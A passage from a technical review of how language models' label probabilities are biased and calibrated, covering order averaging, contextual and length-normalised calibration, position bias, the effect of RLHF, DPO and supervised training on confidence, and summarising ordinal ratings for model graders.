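| Batch average | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured accuracy and not calibration.

A batch average does not separate the model's bias from the real frequency of the labels. Suppose 10% of comments are hateful and a well-calibrated classifier gives "hateful" an average score of 0.10. Batch calibration treats that low average as bias and lowers the threshold for "hateful" from 0.5 to 0.10. A comment's score of 0.30 rises to 0.79. The method is therefore safest when the labels are about equally common. A user who knows the real frequencies can multiply the adjusted scores by them before renormalising, which restores the original 0.30 in this example.

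### Averaging over option orders

When the prompt lists the options, the user can cancel the model's preference for a letter or position without estimating it, by asking the same question with the options in different orders and averaging each option's probability across the orders. For four options, four rotations put every option in every position once.

In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026), Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three rotations, "heat" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had the rest. But each wrong option was at A only once, so "heat" has the highest average probability over the four rotations.

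Suppose the earlier preference of 0.80 to 0.20 is for the letters A and B, and an option scores 0.70 as A. Swapping the letters gives the same option a score of 0.13 as B. Averaging the log-probabilities over the two orders and renormalising gives 0.37, exactly the same result as dividing by the prior, because each option has had each letter once. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.41, which is a little closer to 0.5, so disagreement between the orders lowers the confidence.

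In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured the effect on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. They averaged probabilities, though averaging log-probabilities or taking a majority vote gave similar accuracy.

| Model | Orders averaged | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 54.7% | 0.579 | 0.032 | 0.721 |
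| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 71.3% | 0.797 | 0.084 | 0.796 |

Order averaging improved accuracy and calibration, and slightly improved discrimination. Lower confidence accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the fall in ECE, and higher accuracy for the rest. Both models are very small and had a lot of bias to remove. The method may help even more with models whose weights have been heavily compressed to save memory. When Khan and colleagues rounded the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, it chose position A 78% of the time and its ECE rose to 0.332. Averaging four orders reduced the ECE to 0.087.

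PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, takes less compute. It estimates the letter prior on a small sample of questions, then divides the letter probabilities by that prior on the rest. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with running each question in two orders, the original and its reverse, and multiplying each option's two probabilities. They tested 41 open models on benchmarks with at least four options per question. The last column gives the difference between accuracy when the correct answer has the best letter and accuracy when it has the worst.

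| Correction | Change in accuracy (points) | Accuracy range across letters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 |
| Letter prior (PriDe) | +0.5 | 9.6 |
| Order and its reverse | +2.8 | 8.2 |
| Both | +2.9 | 5.3 |

PriDe and the reversed order narrow the range about equally, but they do so differently. If every option appears once in every position, an answer that stays with the same option lands once on each letter. Only answers that change with the order can make the overall choice of letters uneven. Ok and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the letters' shares is a product:

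$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{all answers}) = \text{flip rate} \times \mathrm{SD}(\text{answers to questions that flip})$$

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order. PriDe mainly spreads the chosen answers more evenly over the letters and leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining the original and reversed orders removes about a third of the flips. This cancels a preference for early letters over late ones, but not a preference for A and D over B and C, because reversal only swaps A with D and B with C.

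Fewer flips don't always mean more correct answers. Combining two orders increased the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 percentage points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Agreement between orders is still useful as a confidence score. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the share of orders that agreed with the averaged answer had an AUROC of 0.705 for the smaller model and 0.795 for the larger one, close to that of the averaged probability.

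### Correcting labels of several tokens

Contextual calibration, which divides a label's score by its score on an empty input, becomes unreliable when labels differ in length. A long label's total probability on the empty input can be tiny, and dividing by it can produce a huge ratio. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) illustrates this by using the long opening passage of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a label alongside five sentiment labels. For a comment that a product had changed the writer's life for the better, Llama 3.1 8B gave "positive" a score of 0.86, "very positive" 0.13 and the Dickens passage about 10⁻¹⁴. After contextual calibration, the passage had a score of 0.99.

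Their method, normalized contextual calibration (NCC), applies length normalisation before dividing. For a label of *n* tokens, the score before renormalising is

$$\frac{P(\ell \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(\ell \mid \varnothing)^{1/n}} = \left(\frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(\ell \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{1/n}$$

With a single empty input, NCC is thus contextual calibration with an *n*th root, which makes the ratios for long labels less extreme. (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense average over five empty inputs.) In the example, "very positive" rises to 0.81 and the Dickens passage falls to 0.04.

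They tested NCC on eight datasets with 4 to 150 labels, using five examples in each prompt. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with F1 weighting all labels equally, were:

| Score | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 54.2% | 0.270 |
| Length-normalised | 54.7% | 0.135 |
| Contextual calibration | 15.4% | 0.635 |
| NCC | 63.5% | 0.133 |

Length normalisation produces almost all of the improvement in calibration, and dividing by the prior produces almost all of the improvement in F1. Across five models, NCC's average F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than the next-best method's.

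These gains are probably larger than most users would see, because the prompts did not list the allowed labels. With five examples and 77 or 150 labels, the model had little information about what the labels were. On the two datasets where the examples covered every label, NCC did worse than total probability, with F1 falling from 83.8% to 78.0% on AG News and from 42.3% to 38.2% on five-level movie reviews. When a batch average replaced the empty inputs, still with length normalisation, F1 matched that of total probability on AG News, reached 49.5% on the reviews and averaged 65.9% over all eight datasets.

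### Prompt and order effects in recent models

Large models show less position bias, but they still have some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to A, then B, C and D. The table shows the difference between the best and worst position, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
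|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The effect was often larger outside English. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually reduces position bias, but it also tends to push the final label's probability towards 1, so it is a poor remedy for someone who needs the score.

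Specialised models can be much less stable. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested a medical model with five option orders, and only 23.4% of questions got the same answer in all five. With worked examples in the prompt, the model chose A for 76% of questions, although A was correct for only 32.2%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten recent commercial and open models on 200 sentences from film reviews, with five labels from "very negative" to "very positive". They reversed the numbering of the labels, reordered the 25 examples, and moved some or all of the examples after the sentence. The table gives the share of sentences whose label changed for five of the models:

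| Model | Numbering reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% |

The figures in the last two columns are higher than a single comparison would give, because they count a change under any of several arrangements. Some changes may also be random, since commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the same prompt changed 5.0% of GPT-5.4's labels, compared with 10.0% when the numbering was reversed. For four of the ten models, Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of reversal from this random variation.

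In further tests, neither PriDe nor contextual calibration reduced the changes caused by reversing the labels. This fits Ok and colleagues' finding that dividing by a prior leaves the flip rate almost unchanged.

Accuracy can hide these effects. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models that, like Jev, choose directly among fixed options. When the labels had a natural order, two random option orders gave the same label for 58.1% to 78.0% of texts, compared with at least 95.6% when they didn't. Changing the option order also shifted 5.3 to 10.1 percentage points of probability between labels on the tasks with naturally ordered labels. But average accuracy changed by at most 0.95 points, because many gains and losses cancelled out and switches between two wrong labels didn't affect it. To check how stable the scores are, a user therefore has to rerun some texts with the options in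 another order and compare the scores for each text.

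## How well does the score predict whether the label is correct?

Despite these biases, the top label probability is usually a useful guide to which labels are wrong. In a recent test of five open models on four classification tasks, correct labels scored higher than wrong ones 74% to 82% of the time. But the scores were mostly far too high, and four of the five models were almost as badly calibrated as one that assigns 100% confidence to every label. Models trained only to predict text tend to be much better calibrated, so much of the problem seems to come from the later training that turns them into assistants.

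### Findings up to 2023

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that Google's T5 answered many questions well, but that its probabilities for the candidate answers matched its accuracy poorly. Phrasing each answer in several ways and adding relevant evidence to the input both improved the match.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The models answered multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of an option. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size in almost all cases and improved again when the prompt contained five solved examples.

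The biggest models were also well calibrated on logic questions that were difficult for them, so a model doesn't have to be accurate to be calibrated. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

The charts from Kadavath and colleagues need careful reading because they include every option, not only the one the model chose. In a four-option question, the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one option is right, so the average probability and the average share correct are both 0.25, however overconfident the model is in its chosen answers. Overconfidence can only appear as a curve that is too flat, with options given high probability right less often than predicted and options given low probability right more often. Their ECE figures use only the most probable option.

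OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a text predictor to behave as an assistant. This stage included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. On part of MMLU, the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were correct before post-training, but matched much less closely afterwards. Both versions had about the same average accuracy on multiple-choice exams, so the change was not simply due to lower accuracy.

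Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar change in an RLHF version of their own model. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three evaluations. A single temperature doesn't change how the options rank on any question, so the problem was mostly that the model's probabilities had become too extreme.

Even among assistants, the same score can correspond to very different accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. A threshold chosen for one model can therefore work badly for its successor or predecessor.

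### Recent models

Xie and colleagues provide the most detailed recent figures for renormalised scores. Over all seven of their tasks, the five models' average AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810 and their average ECE from 0.111 to 0.256. These averages combine the four classification tasks with the three on which the models judged their own answers. Separating them gives:

| Model | Accuracy, labels | AUROC, labels | ECE, labels | ECE if always 100% confident | AUROC, own answers | ECE, own answers |
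|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 0.795 | 0.165 | 0.180 | 0.822 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 0.798 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.827 | 0.110 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.6% | 0.740 | 0.254 | 0.264 | 0.760 | 0.259 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.7% | 0.764 | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 0.141 |
| GLM-4-9B | 84.9% | 0.824 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.750 | 0.205 |

The fifth column gives the share of wrong labels for comparison, because a model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. The actual ECE of the Qwen and Gemma models is only slightly lower than their error rate. GLM-4-9B is better calibrated on labels, but its ECE was five times as high when it judged its own answers, so good calibration on one kind of task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

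Ranking labels by score worked for both uses. On each of the four classification tasks, the lowest-scoring fifth of Qwen3-4B's labels contained about half of its errors, compared with the fifth expected in a random sample of the same size.

Self-evaluation may work less well for longer answers. When Müller and colleagues asked models to judge their own long scientific answers, many models gave probabilities near 1, and calibration charts showed no meaningful relationship between the probabilities and correctness. Xie and colleagues tested trivia questions and school mathematics, where answers are probably easier to check than long scientific answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from other sources.

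Overconfidence is not limited to small open models. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) tested four models, using prompts with labelled examples, on eight tasks that included detecting toxic comments, sorting requests by intent and deciding when to use a software tool. Without correction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average ECE of 0.122 with randomly chosen examples, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had 0.183 with examples chosen for similarity to the text being classified.

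More examples usually raised accuracy in these tests but did not reliably improve calibration. On one tool-use task, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed about the same. This differs from the earlier Anthropic result, perhaps because the models in that study had no post-training and it compared only zero examples with five.

### How scores near 1 can still rank labels

An AUROC of 0.8 seems hard to reconcile with nearly constant confidence. The explanation is that the scores differ only after many nines. Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3-4B's answers on BoolQ into ten equal groups by confidence. Five of the groups are shown here, from the least confident tenth to the most confident:

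| Group | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 64.5% |
| 3 | 1.000 | 72.8% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 99.7% |

Nine of the ten groups have the same average confidence to three decimals, yet their accuracy rises from 64.5% to 99.7%. Storing scores to three decimals would lose most of this information. If all the answers in groups 2 to 10 were tied, the AUROC on BoolQ would fall from 0.82 to about 0.61. It is better to save the log-probabilities themselves, or the difference between the top two, at full precision.

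Müller and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of collapse. In their multiple-choice tests, instruction tuning worsened ECE in most model families, and many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Mistral's models were an exception. They call this concentration of probability polarisation and argue that a polarised model has lost any signal that could separate right answers from wrong ones. In their view, differences between such extreme logits are mostly noise, so recalibration cannot recover a useful signal.

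The BoolQ figures are a clear counterexample, since the extreme scores are still very informative. Müller and colleagues did not evaluate AUROC, and a calibration chart can't show how scores rank within its top bin. Their claim may still hold for particular models, especially on hard questions that take several steps of reasoning. Computing AUROC from full-precision scores can show whether they still rank correct labels above incorrect ones in a given case.

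Extreme scores can also be misleading. When Qwen3-4B judged its own trivia answers, the least confident tenth had an average score of 0.000, but 16.5% of those answers were right. The fifth-lowest tenth had an average score of 1.000, but only 45.4% were right. Between these two groups, the score went from near 0 to near 1 while accuracy changed fairly gradually.

### Why the training objective matters

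Text predictors learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose that, among texts the model can't tell apart, a share *q* have the label "spam". If the model gives "spam" a probability *p*, its expected loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q) \log(1-p)$$

The average log loss is lowest when *p*, the probability the model gives "spam", equals *q*, the share of texts that are spam. If *q* is 0.70, the loss is 0.61 when *p* is 0.70 and 0.93 when *p* is 0.95. The higher probability adds more loss on the 30% of texts that aren't spam than it removes on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, uses the same loss.

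Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers that the model produces. If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong label earns 0, the expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p(2q-1)$$

Whenever *q* is above 0.5, the average reward keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. In the example, a model that answers "spam" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers "spam" gets 0.70. Choosing each label as often as it is likely to be correct would therefore lower the model's reward.

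Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With a penalty weight *β*, the best log-odds for "spam" are the original log-odds plus

$$\frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

Xie and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in one experiment, which would give a shift of 400. Real training stops long before the shift gets that large, but even a shift of 10 would raise a score of 0.70 to almost 1. The formula also suggests why training can preserve the ranking. The shift increases with *q*, so an ideal model that started out calibrated would still order its labels correctly.

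Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It compares the trained model with the original one and rewards it for widening the gap between the two answers. Suppose there are two labels and the preferred answer is always the reference label. The ideal change in log-odds is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *β* is now DPO's own setting. At 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, a calibrated score of 0.70 would end up with 21 times its original log-odds, or a probability of about 0.99999998. In this ideal case a temperature of 21 would restore the original score exactly. Actual training is less tidy and can damage the ranking too.

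### When calibration emerges by itself

A model minimizes cross-entropy by matching the frequencies, but no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers a theory of why base models are often calibrated anyway. The theory relies on the weaker condition that no simple adjustment of the model's confidence would lower its loss.

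Consider all questions on which the model gives its top answer a confidence *c*. An adjustment multiplies the probability of that answer by *e*^*τ* and rescales everything to sum to one, so the confidence becomes

$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c}$$

If the top answer is right with frequency *a*, a very small adjustment changes the expected loss by *c* − *a* per unit of *τ*. This rate is zero only if the confidence *c* equals the accuracy *a*. Otherwise, raising or lowering the confidence could reduce the loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, setting *τ* to −0.44 lowers its confidence to 60% and its expected loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss.

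They then assume that training on vast amounts of text finds such easy improvements. This is plausible, and there are proofs of related but weaker claims. The argument needs one more step for answers of several tokens. To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust the probability of its first token before it has written the answer, which is easy only if it can predict which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that such a model could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but not that training would teach the model to do so.

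This last requirement is easy to meet with single-token labels because the next-token probabilities are already the distribution of answers. The theory therefore applies most directly to a base model that answers immediately on the kind of data it was trained on. It makes no such prediction for a model whose last training stage used rewards or preferences.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended trivia and mathematics questions, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident,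 because the most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a weak majority.

The finding that small base models do as well as large ones differs from what Kadavath and colleagues saw with lettered options. This may be because small models struggle to connect a letter with its option, which they don't have to do when they write the answer itself.

The theory's conditions are meant to be sufficient for calibration, but models can be calibrated without meeting them. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because popular text often repeats the misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that large models were well calibrated on it when the prompt included the answer options. GLM-4-9B's label scores are also better than the theory predicts for an assistant.

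### A direct test of three training methods

Xie and colleagues compared the training methods on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained separate copies with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning). They trained each copy on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps.

| Version | AUROC, all seven tasks | ECE, all seven tasks | Accuracy, labels | Average confidence, labels | AUROC, labels | ECE, labels |
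|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.806 | 0.163 | 82.0% | 98.5% | 0.795 | 0.165 |
| Supervised | 0.879 | 0.034 | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.857 | 0.022 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 | 85.5% | 99.4% | 0.778 | 0.139 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 | 87.5% | 99.4% | 0.791 | 0.120 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking. On the classification tasks, average confidence fell by ten points and ended up almost equal to accuracy.

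Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their averages only partly support this. Average ECE improved (fell) under both methods, and average AUROC worsened only under DPO. Most of that drop came from the mathematics task, where AUROC for the model's judgements of its own answers fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the four classification tasks, both methods lowered AUROC slightly, GRPO by more than DPO.

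ECE fell only because the models gave more correct answers, as Xie and colleagues point out. The lower ECE is therefore not a sign of better confidence scores. Both methods raised average confidence on the classification tasks from 98.5% to 99.4%, although it was already far too high. The new ECE was about 95% of what constant 100% confidence would have given, compared with 91% for the original.

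The choice of threshold also affects the supervised model much more than the original. In another test, each model looked up documents for any trivia question on which its confidence fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25.0% to 30.6% for the original model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% for the supervised one.

The experiment supports the theory, but the size of the improvement probably won't carry over to a new task. The training examples came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions and included practice at judging answers. Users could expect a similar improvement if they have thousands of labelled texts for their task, but not if they are writing a prompt for a new one. Supervised training did better than GRPO and DPO with the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. However, the experiment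 tested only one configuration of each method on one model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model family. The base model Mistral 7B and a supervised version of it were much better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. The last training stage is still only a rough guide to calibration, as GLM-4-9B and the Mistral models in Müller and colleagues' tests show.

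### Harder texts

If a model's confidence is nearly 100% on everything, its ECE rises as a task gets harder. Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of 0.154 on BoolQ, where its accuracy was 83.9%, and 0.357 on HellaSwag, where its accuracy was 63.1%. Müller and colleagues also found much higher ECE on mathematics and expert science questions than on MMLU. A calibrated base model's confidence can fall when questions are hard, so these results don't conflict with the lack of correlation on BIG Bench.

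*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, but generally underconfident on easy science and reading questions. This "hard-easy effect" resembles one that psychologists have found in people, and probably occurs because difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. The study measured stated confidence, so its results may not apply to token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in one but not the other.

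A mixture of easy and hard texts can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its labels a score of 0.80 on 100 easy texts and gets 90 right, then gives the same score on 100 hard texts and gets 70 right. Over the whole set it looks perfectly calibrated, because 160 of the 200 labels are correct. A user who cares about one language, topic or type of document should therefore measure calibration on it separately.

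### The number and kind of labels

With *K* labels, the top label probability can't be lower than 1/*K*. A score of 0.55 is barely above the minimum when there are two labels, but with 77 it can mean that one label is far ahead of all the others. A cutoff chosen for a two-label task therefore means something different on a task with more labels, even apart from any difference in calibration.

Reducing a question to two labels doesn't necessarily harm calibration. Kadavath and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false judgements about single options. Their largest model remained well calibrated except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident.

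Scores are less reliable for labels such as "other" and "none of these". When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell significantly and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the largest model was strongly biased against it, and 20 solved examples did not help. Annotation schemes often include a category for texts that fit nowhere else, so that category's scores are worth checking separately.

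Scores are harder to interpret when label names are long and the model writes its answer freely. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on nine datasets but analysed calibration on only one, whose labels were mostly one or two words long. On datasets with longer or more varied label names, the models more often worded their answers differently from the official labels, which made the probability of the written text a much noisier measure of confidence in a label.

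### Wrong reference labels

Every measure of correctness depends on the reference labels, and these contain mistakes. Suppose there are two labels and a random share *e* of the references is wrong. A model whose true accuracy is *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident, because the labels it scores at 0.95 would appear to be right only 86% of the time.

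The effect on AUROC can be larger. For example, if a model with 90% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.90 is tested on reference labels of which 5% are wrong, its measured AUROC falls to 0.77. About a third of its apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels, where the model was right and its confidence was often justified. These mistakes make up a larger share of apparent errors when the model is more accurate, so a low AUROC for a very accurate model is a reason to reread the texts it supposedly got wrong.

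Some disagreements between a model and a dataset's labels are systematic. On AG News, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% across six of the ten confidence groups, so accuracy barely depended on confidence across those groups. After supervised training, accuracy was above 96% in each of the top six groups. The likely explanation is that the model had been drawing the line between categories such as business and technology differently from the dataset, and that it learned the dataset's conventions from the training examples. Training could not have taught it to predict random labeling mistakes in new texts.

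Researchers who write their own category definitions face the same risk. Wang and Li cite evidence that models can depart from a codebook's definitions even when their final labels look plausible. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that better model outputs, including calibrated probabilities, can't by themselves correct bias from poorly defined categories. For example, if the prompt doesn't specify whether a strike counts as a protest, a model can consistently assign high probabilities to labels based on the wrong concept of protest.

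### Changes in the data

A score that works on one collection of texts can fail on another. Kadavath and colleagues found this with a related measure, a model's prediction, from the question alone, of whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, where they were almost all too low. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and story completion together raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853. The improvement that Xie and colleagues achieved with supervised fine-tuning could also be limited to familiar tasks, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

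Calibration can fail even if the texts in each category stay the same and only the categories' frequencies change. Suppose a score for "hateful" is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the comments are hateful. On a site where only 5% are hateful, the odds that a comment with a given score is hateful are 19 times lower. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to odds of 9 to 19 instead of 9 to 1, so only 32% of the comments with that score are hateful. Test sets often contain equal numbers of each label even though the texts people want to classify rarely do.

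## How should the probabilities of ordered ratings be read?

Suppose a model rates two product reviews from 1 to 5. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 3. For the second, it assigns 0.6 to a rating of 5 and 0.4 to a rating of 1. The first split shows mild doubt between neighbouring ratings, while the second is close to a contradiction. Yet both have a top label probability of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.97 bits, because neither measure accounts for the order of the labels.

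Treating the ratings as numbers lets us distinguish the two reviews by standard deviation, which is 0.49 for the first and 1.96 for the second, close to the maximum of 2 on this scale. This assumes that the steps between ratings are equal.

### Mode, median, mean and variance

The mode is the most probable rating. The median is the lowest rating at which the running total of the probabilities, counted from the bottom of the scale, reaches 0.5. The mean *μ* weights each rating *k* by its renormalised probability, and the variance *σ*² is the average squared distance from the mean:

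$$\mu = \sum_k k\,\hat{p}(k), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_k (k - \mu)^2\,\hat{p}(k)$$

In the running example, the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 had probabilities of 0.025, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.075. The mode and the median are both 4. The mean is 3.73, the variance is 0.40, and the standard deviation is 0.63.

The best number to report depends on the cost of mistakes. If the true rating *Y* follows the model's distribution, the mode is wrong least often, the median has the smallest average absolute error, and the mean has the smallest average squared error. The last of these follows from splitting the expected squared error of reporting a number *a* into two parts:

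$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - a)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - a)^2$$

The second part is zero when *a* is the mean. The remaining error is the variance, so the variance is a natural measure of uncertainty to report beside the mean.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give an example in which the three summaries differ. For a short review of a keyboard, a model gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The expected errors work out as follows:

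| Reported rating | Chance of being wrong | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Median, 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean, 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

A model's distribution may be wrong, so these advantages need testing. Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per text from Google's PaLM-2 models and gave more weight to the more probable ones. They then compared the weighted mean or median with the answer the model wrote by choosing the most probable token at each step. The models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, evaluated by root mean squared error, and predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, evaluated by mean absolute error.

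| Model size | Similarity error, written answer | Similarity error, mean | Star error, written answer | Star error, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The gains are consistent but small, and they shrink as the models get larger. In another test, which is closer to reading label probabilities, the researchers scored 11 fixed values from 0 to 5 with FLAN-T5 and took the mean. This lowered the large model's similarity error from 0.675 to 0.640 but raised the extra-large model's error from 0.713 to 0.741, although the paper describes the method as a general improvement.

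### Agreement with human ratings

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) popularized weighted ratings for model graders with G-Eval, a method for judging summaries and dialogue. They noticed that one rating, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated the output. Models also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Taking the mean of the rating distribution gives fractional scores that can separate those texts.

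On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the average correlations with those ratings over four aspects of quality were:

| Grader | Spearman, single rating | Spearman, mean | Kendall, single rating | Kendall, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

Both statistics compare rankings, but they give conflicting results for GPT-4. G-Eval attributes this to ties. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of summaries that the grader and the humans put in the same or the opposite order. A tied pair counts as neither, which can raise the correlation of a grader that gives many equal scores. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 samples. With a standard deviation of 0.63, as in the running example, the mean of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.14, which could hide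 small differences between summaries.

Ties also explain most of the advantage of the mean in a later and broader comparison. Wang and colleagues, whose work on model graders showed that reasoning narrows the rating distribution, found that the mean predicted human preferences more accurately than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also tried other summaries. One was the rating at the first percentile, which is low if there is even a 1% chance of a low rating. Another was a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a measure of the spread below the mean:

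$$\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mu - Y,\, 0)^2\right]}$$

In the running example this lowers 3.73 to 3.24. For graders that rated each response from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the results on RewardBench were:

| Summary | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, ties | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 17% | 72.2% | 35% |
| Median | 84.6% | 17% | 73.6% | 29% |
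| Rounded mean | 85.2% | 16% | 75.0% | 26% |
| First percentile | 84.3% | 16% | 76.0% | 23% |
| Mean | 88.0% | – | 79.3% | – |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | – | 79.9% | – |

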